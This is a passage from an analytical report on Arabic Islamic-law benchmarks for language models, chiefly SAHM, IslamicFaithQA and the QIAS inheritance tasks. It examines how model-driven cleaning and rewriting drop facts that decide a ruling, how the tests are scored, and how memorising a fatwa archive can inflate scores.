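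MAFQA favours complicated questions, unlike the 2015 competition, which favoured short ones. Al-Qahtani and colleagues use subquestions, which leave room for conditions such as whether the worshipper is able to stand. The final answer can then keep both of ibn Uthaymin's rulings, as theirs does. But 388 questions chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to what people usually ask.

### What SAHM filtered out

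The paper on SAHM, the finance benchmark, describes the whole process most fully. Elbadry and colleagues downloaded about 20,000 fatwas from 13 websites. They removed duplicates by comparing the records with Fatwaset, then sorted the rest into 11 financial topics. The final dataset has 11,953 records, 9,953 for training models and 2,000 for testing them.

The filter removed about 8,000 fatwas, or 40% of the original download. Many were presumably duplicates, and some may have been off-topic or too poor to use. Elbadry and colleagues don't give a breakdown, so readers can't tell whether the filter removed more long personal questions than short general ones.

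The sources are also less varied than the paper claims. The text mentions seven Arab countries, but the list of websites covers only five (Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Jordan, Qatar and Syria), and eight of the 13 sites are Saudi. IslamQA is the only site listed as Syrian, possibly just because its founder was born there. A site's country matters because it is often the only hint of whose customs a mufti had in mind, though a fatwa on a Saudi website can answer a questioner in Morocco.

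Zakat, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth, accounts for 4,888 of the 11,953 records. Another 2,454 are about *riba* (usury or interest) and 1,389 about *murabaha*, a form of cost-plus financing. Only 32 are about *sukuk*, the Islamic counterpart of bonds.

Personal facts are especially important because so many of the questions are about zakat. The zakat calculator in *Fanar-Sadiq* requires the type and amount of each of a person's assets, and the debts he can deduct. For crops, the rate depends on how the farmer irrigates them. Without these details, a zakat question might still have a correct general answer, but nobody could work out what the questioner owes.

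### The cleaning instructions

Elbadry and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to clean the records, and they print the instructions they gave it. The model received each fatwa's title, question and answer, and returned a cleaned question and answer. They told it to remove only inessential material, not to summarise or rephrase, and to keep the original wording as far as possible.

The model had to remove greetings, honorifics, "personal appeals" and formal closings from the question. It also had to remove the scholar's name, unless the questioner wanted that scholar's opinion. It had to strip the answer of formal openings and closings, links and the numbers of other fatwas, but keep quotations from the Qur'an, hadith attributions and any opinions of other scholars that the mufti cited.

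These careful instructions do not require the model to remove the questioner's age, country or circumstances, and the rule against rephrasing should keep most of these facts in the question. A greeting to "his eminence the sheikh" does not affect a ruling about interest.

The risk is in sentences that combine an appeal with relevant facts. The examples of personal appeals are polite phrases, but a questioner might write "please help me, I am a widow with three children and no income", which includes facts that could decide whether she may receive zakat. A model could remove the whole sentence and still appear to have followed the instructions. The model also receives the title but doesn't return it, so a fact that appears only there is lost unless the model moves it into the question.

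Elbadry and colleagues were stricter when they had Gemini write questions from the AAOIFI finance standards for the same benchmark. They told it not to omit conditions, constraints or qualifiers that affect the ruling. The fatwa instructions have no equivalent line, only a requirement to preserve the "juristic intent", so the model has to judge which facts matter.

Removing references to other fatwas can also remove a condition. Muftis often give a short answer and send the reader to an earlier fatwa for the details, as the scholar did in the question about graves. Without the reference, the short answer looks complete. But Elbadry and colleagues kept the web address of each source, so someone with the full dataset should be able to find the original fatwa and usually learn who gave it, even though the item no longer names him.

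Some answers mainly refer the reader to another fatwa or link and give no substantial ruling of their own. The model had to flag these, which is a sensible precaution because they would be useless as reference answers. But Elbadry and colleagues don't report how many records the model flagged or what happened to them. The flag also doesn't cover an answer that gives a substantial ruling and leaves only the exception to the linked fatwa.

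Two native Arabic speakers then reviewed 10% of the cleaned records in each topic for clarity, faithful language and correctness. The paper doesn't report how many errors they found.

The free-text inputs in the test set average 64 words. This may include a fixed instruction of 17 Arabic words before every question, but the questions themselves would still average about 47. "What is the ruling on interest?" takes about five words, so many of the questions probably still include the questioner's circumstances. The standard deviation is 36 words, so the set probably also has plenty of short questions with hardly any background.

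### Turning the questions into multiple choice

To make SAHM's multiple-choice items, Gemini 2.5 Pro further converted each of the 2,000 test pairs into a question with four options. Judging by the published statistics, this step seems to have done more than add options to existing questions.

The multiple-choice inputs average 93 words, presumably including the options, with a standard deviation of only 15. If Gemini had only added options to the free-text questions, the lengths should vary about as much as before, or more. A free-text input one standard deviation longer than average has 100 words, more than the average multiple-choice input. So Gemini almost certainly rewrote many questions to a more even length and cut the most from the longest ones, which probably included the most circumstances.

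Elbadry and colleagues anticipated some of the danger. Their reviewers saw each multiple-choice item beside the original pair and had to identify the ruling, its conditions and its exceptions. They had to reject an item if it oversimplified the issue, changed "critical context" such as the conditions or the scenario, allowed more than one correct answer, or mixed schools of law in a way that confused the ruling. The question also had to include enough context to be answered without the original.

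Reviewers who applied these rules well would catch most of the problems that matter here, but they would need a jurist's skill to know which missing fact would change the answer. Elbadry and colleagues call the benchmark expert-verified and describe the people who checked the finance standards as Islamic finance experts, but they describe the reviewers of the fatwa items only as native Arabic speakers.

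It is also unclear what "original" means in this review. Gemini made the multiple-choice items from the cleaned pairs. If the reviewers compared the items with those pairs rather than with the archive's own text, they could not have noticed a fact that the cleaning had removed.

In a pilot phase, two reviewers checked items independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). They discussed their disagreements, and then one of them checked the remaining items alone. A final audit found that 95% of the items matched their source pairs exactly, and Elbadry and colleagues discarded the other 5%.

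Discarding 5% of 2,000 items should leave 1,900, but the paper's statistics still list 2,000. The team may have replaced the rejected items or started with a larger set. The 5% covers items rejected for all kinds of faults, including poor wrong-answer options and bad grammar, so it doesn't show how often a condition disappeared.

### A second rewrite in IslamicFaithQA

Bhatia and colleagues took existing items from Hajj-FQA, QIAS and PalmX, keeping only the hardest where a dataset rated difficulty. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn each item into a short factual question with a single answer. A test question based on Hajj-FQA is therefore at least two steps removed from what the person originally wrote to the mufti.

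The printed instructions require the model to write a direct and specific question about the core ruling, answerable in one to three sentences. The model must also avoid "hypothetical scenarios or complex ethical dilemmas". These restrictions are probably there because the benchmark's marking is strict.

The facts in a fatwa question often look like a hypothetical scenario. One example is "A woman has completed the main circuits and then begins menstruating. May she leave Mecca?" The first sentence contains the fact that decides the answer. A model that followed the instruction closely might shorten the question to "May a menstruating woman leave Mecca without the farewell circuits?", which omits that fact and so no longer has a single correct answer.

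Inheritance law is the largest topic in the benchmark, at 26.4% of the questions, and an inheritance problem normally consists of a list of relatives. GPT-4.1 therefore can't have simply deleted the questioner's details every time. It must have either kept some of these lists or replaced them with general rules about shares.

The instructions also fit some sources better than others. They describe the input as a multiple-choice question with its correct answer, which matches QIAS and PalmX. Hajj-FQA has question-answer pairs and passages instead, and Bhatia and colleagues don't say whether they used different instructions for it. If GPT-4.1 received only the pair, it rewrote it without the passage that supplied the context.

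The instructions include one finished example for the model to imitate. The question is whether ritual washing is required after eating camel meat, and the answer is that it is, with a hadith as the source. This is the Hanbali position, but the other three Sunni schools generally don't require washing. The answer therefore depends on the questioner's school, which the example leaves out while giving one answer as fact.

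The answer format adds material as well as removing it. GPT-4.1 had to name the verse, hadith or scholarly consensus that supports each answer, even if the earlier item had not. If the mufti based his ruling on local custom or hardship, a citation added later could make the ruling look like a fixed rule from scripture.

For many items, removing the questioner's details makes no difference. One printed example asks when the time for the dawn prayer begins, and the answer is "at true dawn". No fact about the questioner would change that answer, although the clock time varies from place to place.

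### What annotators did with incomplete questions

Bhatia and colleagues' guidelines for human annotators include a short section on questions that might lack context. If a question is underspecified or has several valid answers, the annotator should still choose the best topic. The difficulty rating should reflect what someone would need to answer the question responsibly, so it is often higher when the answer needs many qualifications. The annotator should also mention the problem in the notes, if the software has a place for them.

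The guidelines don't tell annotators to repair an incomplete question or remove it from the test. Such a question can therefore stay in and count as hard, although the difficulty comes from a missing fact that knowledge can't supply. Bhatia and colleagues don't report how many questions received a note.

A borderline example in the guidelines asks whether someone who touched their spouse and then prayed had lost their ritual washing through the touch. The guidelines suggest a difficulty of 3 out of 5, for a question that needs several steps of reasoning. The Shafi'i and Hanafi schools give opposite answers, so a person would have to know the questioner's school before giving a single ruling. The guidelines' examples are not items from the benchmark, but they show how annotators learned to treat this kind of question.

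If the people who built the source datasets rated difficulty in a similar way, keeping only the hardest questions would also have increased the share of incomplete ones. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

Three human annotators judged each item in a subset of the data, but only for difficulty and topic. They agreed 82.96% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Bhatia and colleagues write in their ethics statement that people verified the language models' output. But in the annotation they describe, nobody compared the rewritten questions with the original items, so it couldn't have shown whether the rewriting had dropped a condition.

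### One question under both sets of instructions

The table compares the two approaches using the 2008 question about graves, which is a real released item. The second column describes the item as Nakov and colleagues print it. The last two columns are predictions made by applying the written instructions for SAHM and IslamicFaithQA to it by hand, not items from either dataset.

| Detail | 2015 item | SAHM cleaning | IslamicFaithQA rewriting |
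|---|---|---|---|
| Title about water for birds and animals | Kept | Dropped as a separate field; the body has the same facts | Dropped |
| Topic category and date | Kept | Not in the model's output | Date dropped; new category |
| Sprinkling water on the grave | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cup at the head of the grave, meant as charity | Kept | Kept | Dropped or shortened |
| Scented plants, watered on Fridays | Kept | Kept | Probably dropped |
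| "Thanks" at the end | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ruling: innovation, or leads to false beliefs | Kept | Kept | Altered to a single short ruling |
| Advice to give animals water elsewhere | Kept | Kept | Probably dropped |
| Numbers of the two related fatwas | Blank | Dropped, along with the reference | Dropped |
| Exception for firming up the soil | Only in a "related" answer | Absent | Absent |

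SAHM's cleaning would leave the questioner's account almost unchanged. The result of the second rewrite depends on which detail GPT-4.1 treats as the core of the question. It could produce the question "What is the ruling on leaving water on a grave for birds, as an act of charity?" with the answer "It is an innovation", which would be a fair summary of what the scholar wrote.

The test question could also be "What is the ruling on sprinkling water on a grave?", with the same answer. This wording is shorter and sounds more like a law book, so it fits the instructions at least as well. But the answer is now wrong for a family that sprinkles water to settle the soil after a burial. A model that mentioned this exception would agree with another fatwa from the same website but disagree with the reference answer.

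Neither set of instructions could restore the exception, because both apply to one question and one answer at a time. Nakov and colleagues kept it only because their task happened to need answers from linked questions.

### Later reuse, and the missing count

Once a dataset is public, other researchers use its items without repeating how they were produced. *Fanar-Sadiq* evaluates its system on the IslamicFaithQA items and on SAHM's free-text fatwa items, which it lists as FatwaQA. The paper gives the topic, language, size and format of both sets. It doesn't mention the cleaning or rewriting, so a reader would have to find the earlier papers to learn that language models had edited the questions.

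Scores on the same fatwa items can change considerably when another paper reuses them. In the original SAHM results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.2 out of 10 on the free-text fatwa items and GPT-5 scored 8.1. In *Fanar-Sadiq*, GPT-5 was ahead on the same set, with 63.6% of its answers correct against 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The two teams used different judges and scoring rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the reversal shows that a ranking on these items depends on more than the items themselves.

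*Fanar-Sadiq* also warns that its users may overlook conditional rulings or treat a summarised answer as applying to everyone, despite differences between schools, places and circumstances. The same warning applies to the reference answers in its tests.

Researchers also train models on the items. Elbadry and colleagues fine-tuned three Arabic models on SAHM's training data. On the multiple-choice fatwa questions, one model improved by 4 percentage points, one hardly changed and one got 2 points worse. *A Recursive Prompt Driven Reasoning Approach* describes a system with separate models, trained on MAFQA, for breaking up a question and for answering the parts. A model trained on pairs that have lost their conditions could learn to give one ruling where a mufti would have given two or asked for more information. This is less likely with MAFQA, at least where its answers keep the conditions.

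It is still unknown how often facts that decide a ruling are lost. Nakov and colleagues, Elbadry and colleagues, and Bhatia and colleagues all describe their methods in some detail, but none reports how many facts were lost between the archive and the finished item. The *Fanar-Sadiq* paper doesn't report this for the items it reuses either. The closest figure is SAHM's 95% match, which covers only the last step of the process.

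SAHM would be the easiest dataset to start counting with, because its builders kept the source addresses. A jurist could take a few hundred items, open the original fatwas, and mark which facts are missing and whether any of them would change the ruling. IslamicFaithQA would be harder, because the output format that Bhatia and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 has fields for a new identification number, a category, a question and an answer, but none for the source item. Unless they kept that link elsewhere, an auditor would first have to match each item to its original question.

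## The QIAS shared tasks on inheritance

QIAS, short for Question-and-Answer in Islamic Studies Assessment, is a shared task, or research competition, that ran in 2025 and 2026. Most of its organisers work at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar. Both rounds covered inheritance, an area of Islamic law where the questioner's story usually doesn't affect the answer. A few facts do affect it, but the questions seldom include them.

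### The 2025 round

*QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) describes two multiple-choice subtasks. The first had 22,000 questions on inheritance with six options each, split into 20,000 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for the final test. An early release had only 11,446 questions.

Fewer than half of the inheritance questions come from fatwas. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted IslamWeb fatwas into 10,446 questions, and the organisers built the other 11,554 with an online inheritance calculator, Almwareeth. Four experts in Islamic studies checked the law and language of each question Gemini wrote. The team also removed equivalent answer options, such as 1/2 and 2/4, and rephrased ambiguous questions.

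An editor can fix an ambiguous question by adding the fact that decides between the readings, or by picking the more common reading and wording the question to fit it. The second method permanently loses the deciding fact. Bouchekif and colleagues don't report which method they used or how many questions they rephrased.

Possibly none of the 1,000 test questions come from fatwas. The early release had 9,446 training questions and 1,000 validation questions, which add up to exactly 10,446, the number made from fatwas. If those are the same questions, the calculator produced the whole test set and everything the organisers later added to the training data, and the final ranking shows how well systems solve calculator exercises. But *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* describes the questions as coming from IslamWeb, so this is only a guess from the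 totals.

The second subtask tested general Islamic knowledge, with questions from 25 classical books. The overview gives the number of questions as 1,400 in one place and 1,700 in another. One question asks how long a resident may wipe over his leather socks instead of washing his feet, and the answer is a day and a night. The word "resident" matters because most schools allow a traveller three days, which is one of the wrong options.

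Forty-four teams took part in the development phase, and 17 or 18 (the overview gives both numbers) went on to the final test. Gumball, a team from three Egyptian universities, won the inheritance subtask with 97.2% correct. They had trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on classical inheritance texts and then on multiple-choice questions. PuxAI, from Vietnam, came second with 95.7% and won the knowledge subtask with 93.7%. The organisers' baseline got 51.5% on inheritance, and the lowest-scoring team got 44.7%.

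The team from New York University Abu Dhabi came third on inheritance with 92.7%. They had three commercial models vote on each answer, and none of the three scored above 88.4% by itself. Another team, HIAST, reached 89.5% with the help of web searches, which often returned IslamWeb pages. If a question was made from an IslamWeb fatwa, such a search could return the original answer.

### Dividing an estate

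One of the printed questions concerns a man who leaves a wife, two daughters, a full brother and 12,000 dirhams. Because he has children, his wife gets 1/8, or 1,500 dirhams. Two or more daughters share 2/3 when there is no son, so his daughters get 8,000 between them. His brother has no fixed fraction and takes the remaining 2,500.

Sometimes the fixed fractions add up to more than the whole estate. Bouchekif and colleagues give the example of a man who leaves a wife, both parents and four daughters. Their shares add up to 27/24. Jurists then use a method called *awl* in Arabic, dividing the estate into 27 parts instead of 24 so that everyone's share shrinks in the same proportion.

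| Heir | Fixed share | Parts of 24 | Share after reduction | From an estate of 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 3 | 3/27 | 3,000 |
| Father | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | 4,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | 4,000 |
| Four daughters | 2/3 | 16 | 16/27 | 16,000 (4,000 each) |
| Total | 9/8 | 27 | 27/27 | 27,000 |

Without the reduction, the heirs' shares would total 30,375 from an estate of 27,000. If the fixed fractions instead add up to less than the whole and no relative is entitled to the remainder, the surplus goes back to the heirs in proportion to their shares. This is known as *radd*.

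The table depends only on which relatives survived the man and how many of each there were. Suppose the eldest daughter had written to a mufti that she gave up her job to nurse her father, that her sisters live abroad and that her mother has no income. These details might well matter if she asked about zakat, but her share of the inheritance would still be 4/27. A calculator can therefore solve inheritance cases from a form listing the types and numbers of relatives, whereas no such form would have been enough for ibn Uthaymin's question about elderly worshippers.

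The list must be complete, though, including relatives who inherit nothing. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the data for the second round, discusses a case in which the dead person leaves a mother, a father and four maternal half-sisters. The father excludes the half-sisters from inheriting. Under the majority view, they still reduce the mother's share from 1/3 to 1/6, and the father gets the other 5/6. If an editor deleted the half-sisters because they inherit nothing, the mother's share would double.

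### What a list of relatives can't settle

Debts and bequests come out of the estate before the heirs get anything, and bequests normally can't exceed a third of what remains after the debts. If the man with four daughters had owed 5,400, his family would divide 21,600, and his wife would get 2,400 instead of 3,000, though her fraction would still be 1/9. So an unmentioned debt can make the answer wrong when a question asks for an amount of money, but not when it asks for fractions.

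The order of deaths can change who the heirs are. One question in *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* is about a childless man whose wife and two brothers died before him. One brother had two sons and two daughters, and the other had two daughters. The question asks what the brothers' sons inherit. Under the usual rules, they take everything and the nieces get nothing.

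If the brothers had outlived the man by even a day, they would have inherited from him, and their daughters would then have inherited from them. If the wife had outlived him, she would have inherited a quarter, which would then have passed to her own heirs. It is still unclear from the question whether these were full brothers. If they shared only a mother with him, their sons would not inherit in this way.

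Religion also matters, as does the timing of any conversion. Muslims generally do not inherit from non-Muslims. One question in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* concerns a Muslim son whose Christian father died before the son converted. The son inherits because neither of them was Muslim when the father died. A questioner who wrote only "I am Muslim and my father was Christian" would have left out the order of the death and the conversion, which decides the answer.

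The schools of law divide some estates differently, most famously when a grandfather survives along with brothers and sisters. One case in the *MAWARITH* paper has four great-granddaughters in the male line, a father's father, two full brothers and five full sisters. The question doesn't name a school, and the reference answer follows the majority view, which gives 2/3 to the great-granddaughters, 1/6 to the grandfather and the last 1/6 to the brothers and sisters. Abu Hanifa held that a grandfather, like a father, excludes brothers and sisters, so in his view the grandfather takes the whole remaining 1/3.

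Jurists have also disagreed about whether a widow or widower can share in a surplus. Under the competition's rule, they can't. If a man leaves a wife and a full sister, the wife gets 1/4 and the sister gets 1/2 plus the remaining 1/4, for a total of 3/4. A minority view attributed to the caliph Uthman lets spouses share in the surplus. Dividing it in proportion to the original shares would give the wife 1/3 and the sister 2/3.

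The overview and the two other 2025 papers quoted here print 21 different inheritance questions in total. Seventeen consist of a list of relatives and a question about how to divide the estate, and three of these also give a sum of money. Of the other four, one gives the order of deaths, one gives the timing of a conversion, one is specifically about the Maliki position, and one is about whether a mother may favour one of her children. None of the 21 mentions a debt or a bequest. One is the case of the wife and the full sister, and it doesn't specify a rule on spouses.

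The researchers chose to print these samples mostly to illustrate models' mistakes, so the full dataset may differ. Most people would also read these questions as they would a textbook exercise, assuming there are no debts unless some are mentioned. A mufti answering a real family can't assume this, which is why the old formula "if the matter is as you have described it" was useful.

Some of the questions look like a completed form, for example "(full brother) number 3, (daughter) number 4". People may have submitted them to IslamWeb like this, in which case the website had removed the family's story before the questions reached Gemini.

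### Seven models on the fatwa questions

The best evidence on the questions made from fatwas is in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, which tested seven models on the 1,000 validation questions. The models had to choose an option and justify it, and none had been trained specifically for the task. They included Fanar and ALLaM, which are Arabic models from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and a model that the French company Mistral adapted for Arabic.

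| Model | Beginner | Advanced | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 74.0% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.8% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| Fanar | 60.4% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Mistral | 58.6% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| ALLaM | 58.0% | 27.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would score about 17%. All seven models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better. The models may have seen some of the original fatwas in training, because IslamWeb is public, but if so, this didn't help the weaker ones much.

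Specialists then examined 142 questions that the four weakest models had all got wrong, and sorted the mistakes of ALLaM, Fanar and LLaMA by type. Between 38% and 48% were mistakes in applying the rules, such as giving a share to a relative whom a closer one excludes. Between 44% and 54% were mistakes in the harder arithmetic, including *awl* and *radd*. About 4% were simple arithmetic slips. For example, ALLaM correctly gave a wife 1/8 of 24,000 but calculated it as 6,000.

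The specialists also had a category for misreading the case, which included ignoring debts, bequests or the order of deaths. It made up 4.2% of ALLaM's mistakes, 4.9% of Fanar's and 0.7% of LLaMA's. Gemini had none, but it got only 13 of the 142 questions wrong. These low figures are not good evidence that models account for such facts. A model can't ignore a debt that the question doesn't mention, and in the printed example of a misreading, the model gave the mother's share when the question was about the half-brothers.

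Models also added facts. In one case a man left a mother, a wife and several brothers and sisters, and Fanar correctly gave the mother 1/6. Its justification was that he had children, but the question doesn't mention any. The mother gets 1/6 because he had brothers and sisters. Multiple-choice scoring gives full marks for a correct answer even when the justification is wrong. The specialists checked the justifications for 40 correct answers and found basic mistakes in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's.

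On disputed points, all the models defaulted to the majority opinion. Asked about the mother and her children, Gemini answered that God has fixed the shares and nobody may change them. The researchers thought a better reply would have mentioned Ahmad ibn Hanbal's view that a parent may give more during her lifetime to a child who is, for instance, very poor or ill. The family's circumstances matter here, but the question mentions only a husband, sons and daughters.

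Gemini also got the Maliki question wrong. The question, about an heir whose sex nobody can determine, names the Maliki school, but Gemini justified its answer with the Shafi'i position. A model may therefore fail to use the deciding fact even when the question includes it.

### The 2026 round

QIAS (2025) announced the second round and acknowledged that the first had not assessed the models' reasoning. In the new round, systems would have to identify the heirs, apply the rules and calculate every share instead of choosing from a list of options.

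The new dataset, MAWARITH, has 12,500 cases, with 12,000 for training and 500 for the test. None comes from a fatwa. The researchers used the Almwareeth calculator to generate combinations of relatives and the correct shares, then turned each combination into a sentence in ordinary Arabic. Experts in Islamic studies wrote out the solution steps, a Gemini model made their style consistent, and the team checked the results. A typical question lists two wives, five daughters and two maternal half-brothers, and asks for everyone's share.

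Bouchekif and colleagues call these questions closer to what real users would ask. They are full sentences, but they still only list relatives. The cases cover 36 types of relative, with up to twelve types in one family. More than nine out of ten are simple cases that need neither *awl* nor *radd*, and the test set has only 39 *awl* cases and five *radd* cases.

The scoring gives partial credit for each stage of the solution:

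Score = 0.30 × heirs + 0.30 × fixed shares + 0.10 × adjustment + 0.30 × final division

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The first score drops if a system misses an heir, adds a false one or gets their numbers wrong. The second and fourth are each the fraction of heirs whose share is right. The third gives credit for recognising whether the case needs *awl*, *radd* or neither, but only if the first two parts are perfect. In the case of the wife, parents and four daughters, a system that got everything right except the final division would score 0.70. In the 2025 format, it would probably have picked a wrong option and scored zero.

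The published formula is surprisingly lenient in accepting any share within 0.1 of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It would accept 1/8 in place of 1/6, for example. A system that omitted the reduction in the worked case would still have every final share within 0.1 of the right answer, and could lose only the 0.10 for the adjustment. The paper isn't clear on whether the scoring program compares final shares as percentages, which would make the same limit much stricter.

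The formula penalizes an answer from a different school much more heavily. A system that correctly solved the case of the grandfather and the siblings by Abu Hanifa's view would omit two of the four types of heir in the reference answer, give the grandfather a larger share than the reference does, and score only about 0.4. The better open models averaged close to this score because they made mistakes.

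The researchers tested six models without special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901, and the best of the others, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.437. The researchers had noticed that models often misread Arabic kinship terms, for example by splitting "four daughters of a son's son" into two kinds of relative, so they also supplied the relatives as a separate list. Even with this help, every model except Gemini identified all the heirs correctly in fewer than a quarter of cases. The most common mistake was to include relatives who should get nothing, such as brothers when the dead man had a son.

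Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, report that 16 teams entered the competition itself. These were the best results among the teams that published a paper:

| Team | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | Small model with a library of solved cases | 0.935 |
| Simplicity | Model reads the question, a program calculates | 0.931 |
| KMS | Prompting existing models | 0.916 |
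| QU-NLP | Small model trained on fatwas, then on inheritance cases | 0.907 |
| PSL | Prompting existing models | 0.898 |

The second-placed system shows that these questions contain little that matters besides the list of relatives. Its language model only extracted the relatives from the Arabic text, and an ordinary program then applied the inheritance rules to that list alone. The system finished 0.004 behind the winner.

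The winning team, Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), describe their method in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*. They wrote their own calculator and used it to generate about 100,000 solved cases. For each new question, their system retrieved the most similar cases and gave them as examples to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters that had scored 0.347 on the development questions by itself. Of the remaining mistakes, 42% concerned which relatives exclude which, 31% involved fractions, 18% involved *awl*, and 9% were formatting problems.

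Swaileh and colleagues point out that inheritance rules differ between schools and between countries' civil codes, and that their own system doesn't cover all the main Sunni schools. The weights they give for the scoring formula differ slightly from those in the *MAWARITH* paper, so it is unclear exactly how the organisers calculated the final scores. The choice of weights could have decided the winner, because first and second place were only 0.004 apart.

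The new format restores the working and the full division of the estate, so a system can no longer get full marks by picking the right letter, although the scoring still doesn't properly measure the quality of its explanation. The questions include no more of the questioner's circumstances than before, and some deciding facts have disappeared. At least a few of the 2025 questions gave the order of deaths or named a school of law. MAWARITH follows the majority opinion throughout and leaves for a later edition the cases in which a mufti would most need to question the family: successive deaths, pregnancies, missing persons and heirs of uncertain sex.

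### Other competitions

Two other shared tasks in 2025 covered related material, but neither involved applying a ruling to a person's circumstances. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, describes PalmX 2025 as the first to test language models on Arabic cultural knowledge. IslamicEval 2025 was about false or invented religious content in models' answers, and included checking quotations and identifying their sources.

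There doesn't seem to have been a shared task based on fatwas in 2024. Bouchekif and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, mention only the Qur'an QA competitions of 2022 and 2023, which both used passages of scripture. They may have missed a smaller event, but on this evidence nearly a decade passed between the IslamWeb half of SemEval-2015 and the next competition to use fatwas.

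## What missing facts cost a test

Inheritance questions still work fairly well when shortened, but most other fatwas depend on more than a list of relatives. Simple arithmetic shows what a test loses each time its builder removes a fact that the answer depends on.

### The highest possible score

If everyone follows the same school of law, the ruling depends only on the question and the questioner's relevant facts. This can be written as r = f(q, c), where r is the ruling, f is the school's doctrine, q is the question and c is the facts. A shortened test item keeps q and r but leaves out c.

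The two men who asked the Prophet about embracing their wives during a fast can serve as an example. Suppose, for simplicity, that the ruling depends only on age, and that 100 men bring the question to a mufti. (These numbers, and all others through the end of the table below, are made up.) He says yes to the 60 who are old and no to the 40 who are young. A test builder then picks one of the 100 fatwas at random and shortens the question to "May a fasting man embrace his wife?"

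A system given only this question can't determine which man asked it. If it has to name one ruling, its best strategy is to always answer yes, which will match the reference answer 60% of the time. More legal knowledge wouldn't help, because even a system that could state the school's rules for old men and young men exactly couldn't determine which rule applies here.

For a whole test, the highest average accuracy A is

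A = Σ_q P(q) × max_r P(r | q)

P(q) is the share of the test's items that ask question q. Each shortened question could have come from many fatwas, and P(r | q) is the share of those fatwas that give ruling r. The term max_r selects the largest of these shares, that of the most common ruling, and Σ_q adds up the results for every question.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 700 have rulings that no fact about the questioner would change, so the best possible system gets them all right. The other 300 each have a 60/40 split like the question about fasting, so that system gets 180 of them right on average. The limit is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, or 88%. The system's score on a particular test would depend on which fatwas the builder picked, but it would usually fall between about 86% and 90%.

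The loss can also be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. The uncertainty that remains about the ruling after reading the question is

H = −Σ_r P(r | q) × log₂ P(r | q)

For a 60/40 split, H is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), or about 0.97 bits. A yes-or-no answer can supply at most one bit, so the builder has removed almost as much information as one such answer can give. One clarifying question about the man's age would recover all of it.

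A missing fact can be important even when the limit is high. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask about eating an animal that died by itself is starving. A system that always answers "forbidden" can score 99%, and the remaining uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. But its answer is wrong for the starving person, who might die from following it.

The limit applies only to systems that must name a single ruling from the shortened question alone. It rises if the question still hints at a removed fact. For example, a system can guess that the man is old if the question mentions his grandchildren. Calculating the limit for a real test would require the facts that its builder removed, so 88% is an illustration, not an estimate for any existing dataset.

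### Remembering the archive

A model can score above the limit if it has memorised the archive. The reference answer comes from a published fatwa, and a model trained on that fatwa may match the question to it and reproduce the ruling the mufti gave this man, even though the item no longer includes his age.

The table compares four imaginary systems on the 1,000-item test. All four get the 700 simpler items right and differ only in how they handle the other 300.

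| System | What it does with the 300 items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | Recalls the published ruling for 120, names the commonest ruling for the rest | 92.8% |
| Best guesser | Always names the commonest ruling | 88.0% |
| Proportional guesser | Names each ruling as often as muftis give it | 85.6% |
| Careful system | Asks for the missing fact and gets no credit | 70.0% |

The model that memorised the fatwas scores highest, though it is no better at law than the others. Its advantage would disappear with a new questioner. If the fatwa it memorised was a yes to an old man, it will give the same answer to a young man who asks the same short question. A mufti's skill is in noticing that the young man needs a different answer, and the model's score doesn't measure that skill.

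A model trained on thousands of fatwas may learn which circumstances usually matter. That is real legal knowledge, so learning from fatwas isn't cheating in itself. A model goes wrong when it recalls one person's ruling and gives it to somebody else.

Developers seldom publish enough about their training data to show whether a model was trained on a given archive. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* states that developers trained several Arabic models, including Jais, ALLaM and Fanar, on collections containing fatwa archives, but it says only that IslamWeb was "presumably included". ALLaM and Fanar still did poorly on the inheritance questions made from that site, so training on an archive evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Gemini had also rewritten the fatwas as multiple-choice questions, which probably made them harder to recognise.

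One project does document its use of fatwas. *Leveraging Domain Adaptation and Data Augmentation to Improve Qur'anic IR* (2023) describes a collection of about 47 million words of English text on Islam, about 4.8 million of them from online fatwa centres. The researchers used the collection for a model that searches the Qur'an, not for a chatbot. Their work shows that researchers collect fatwas, but not that any current chatbot has memorised them.

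*IslamicMMLU* acknowledges that it can't determine whether the models had already read its source texts. But it argues that if memorising were enough, scores on its Qur'an questions would be uniformly high, and they varied by 66.8 percentage points between models. This argument isn't very strong, because some models may have memorised the text while others didn't. The paper also says that its law questions come from structured extracts of a law book and are unlikely to appear word for word in training data.

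That second reason is better, but it doesn't apply to every fatwa test. For SAHM, Elbadry and colleagues told Gemini to keep the original wording. This helps preserve the questioner's circumstances, but it leaves the items close to the website text, which a model could have been trained on. Heavier rewriting makes the items harder for a model to recall but is more likely to lose facts.

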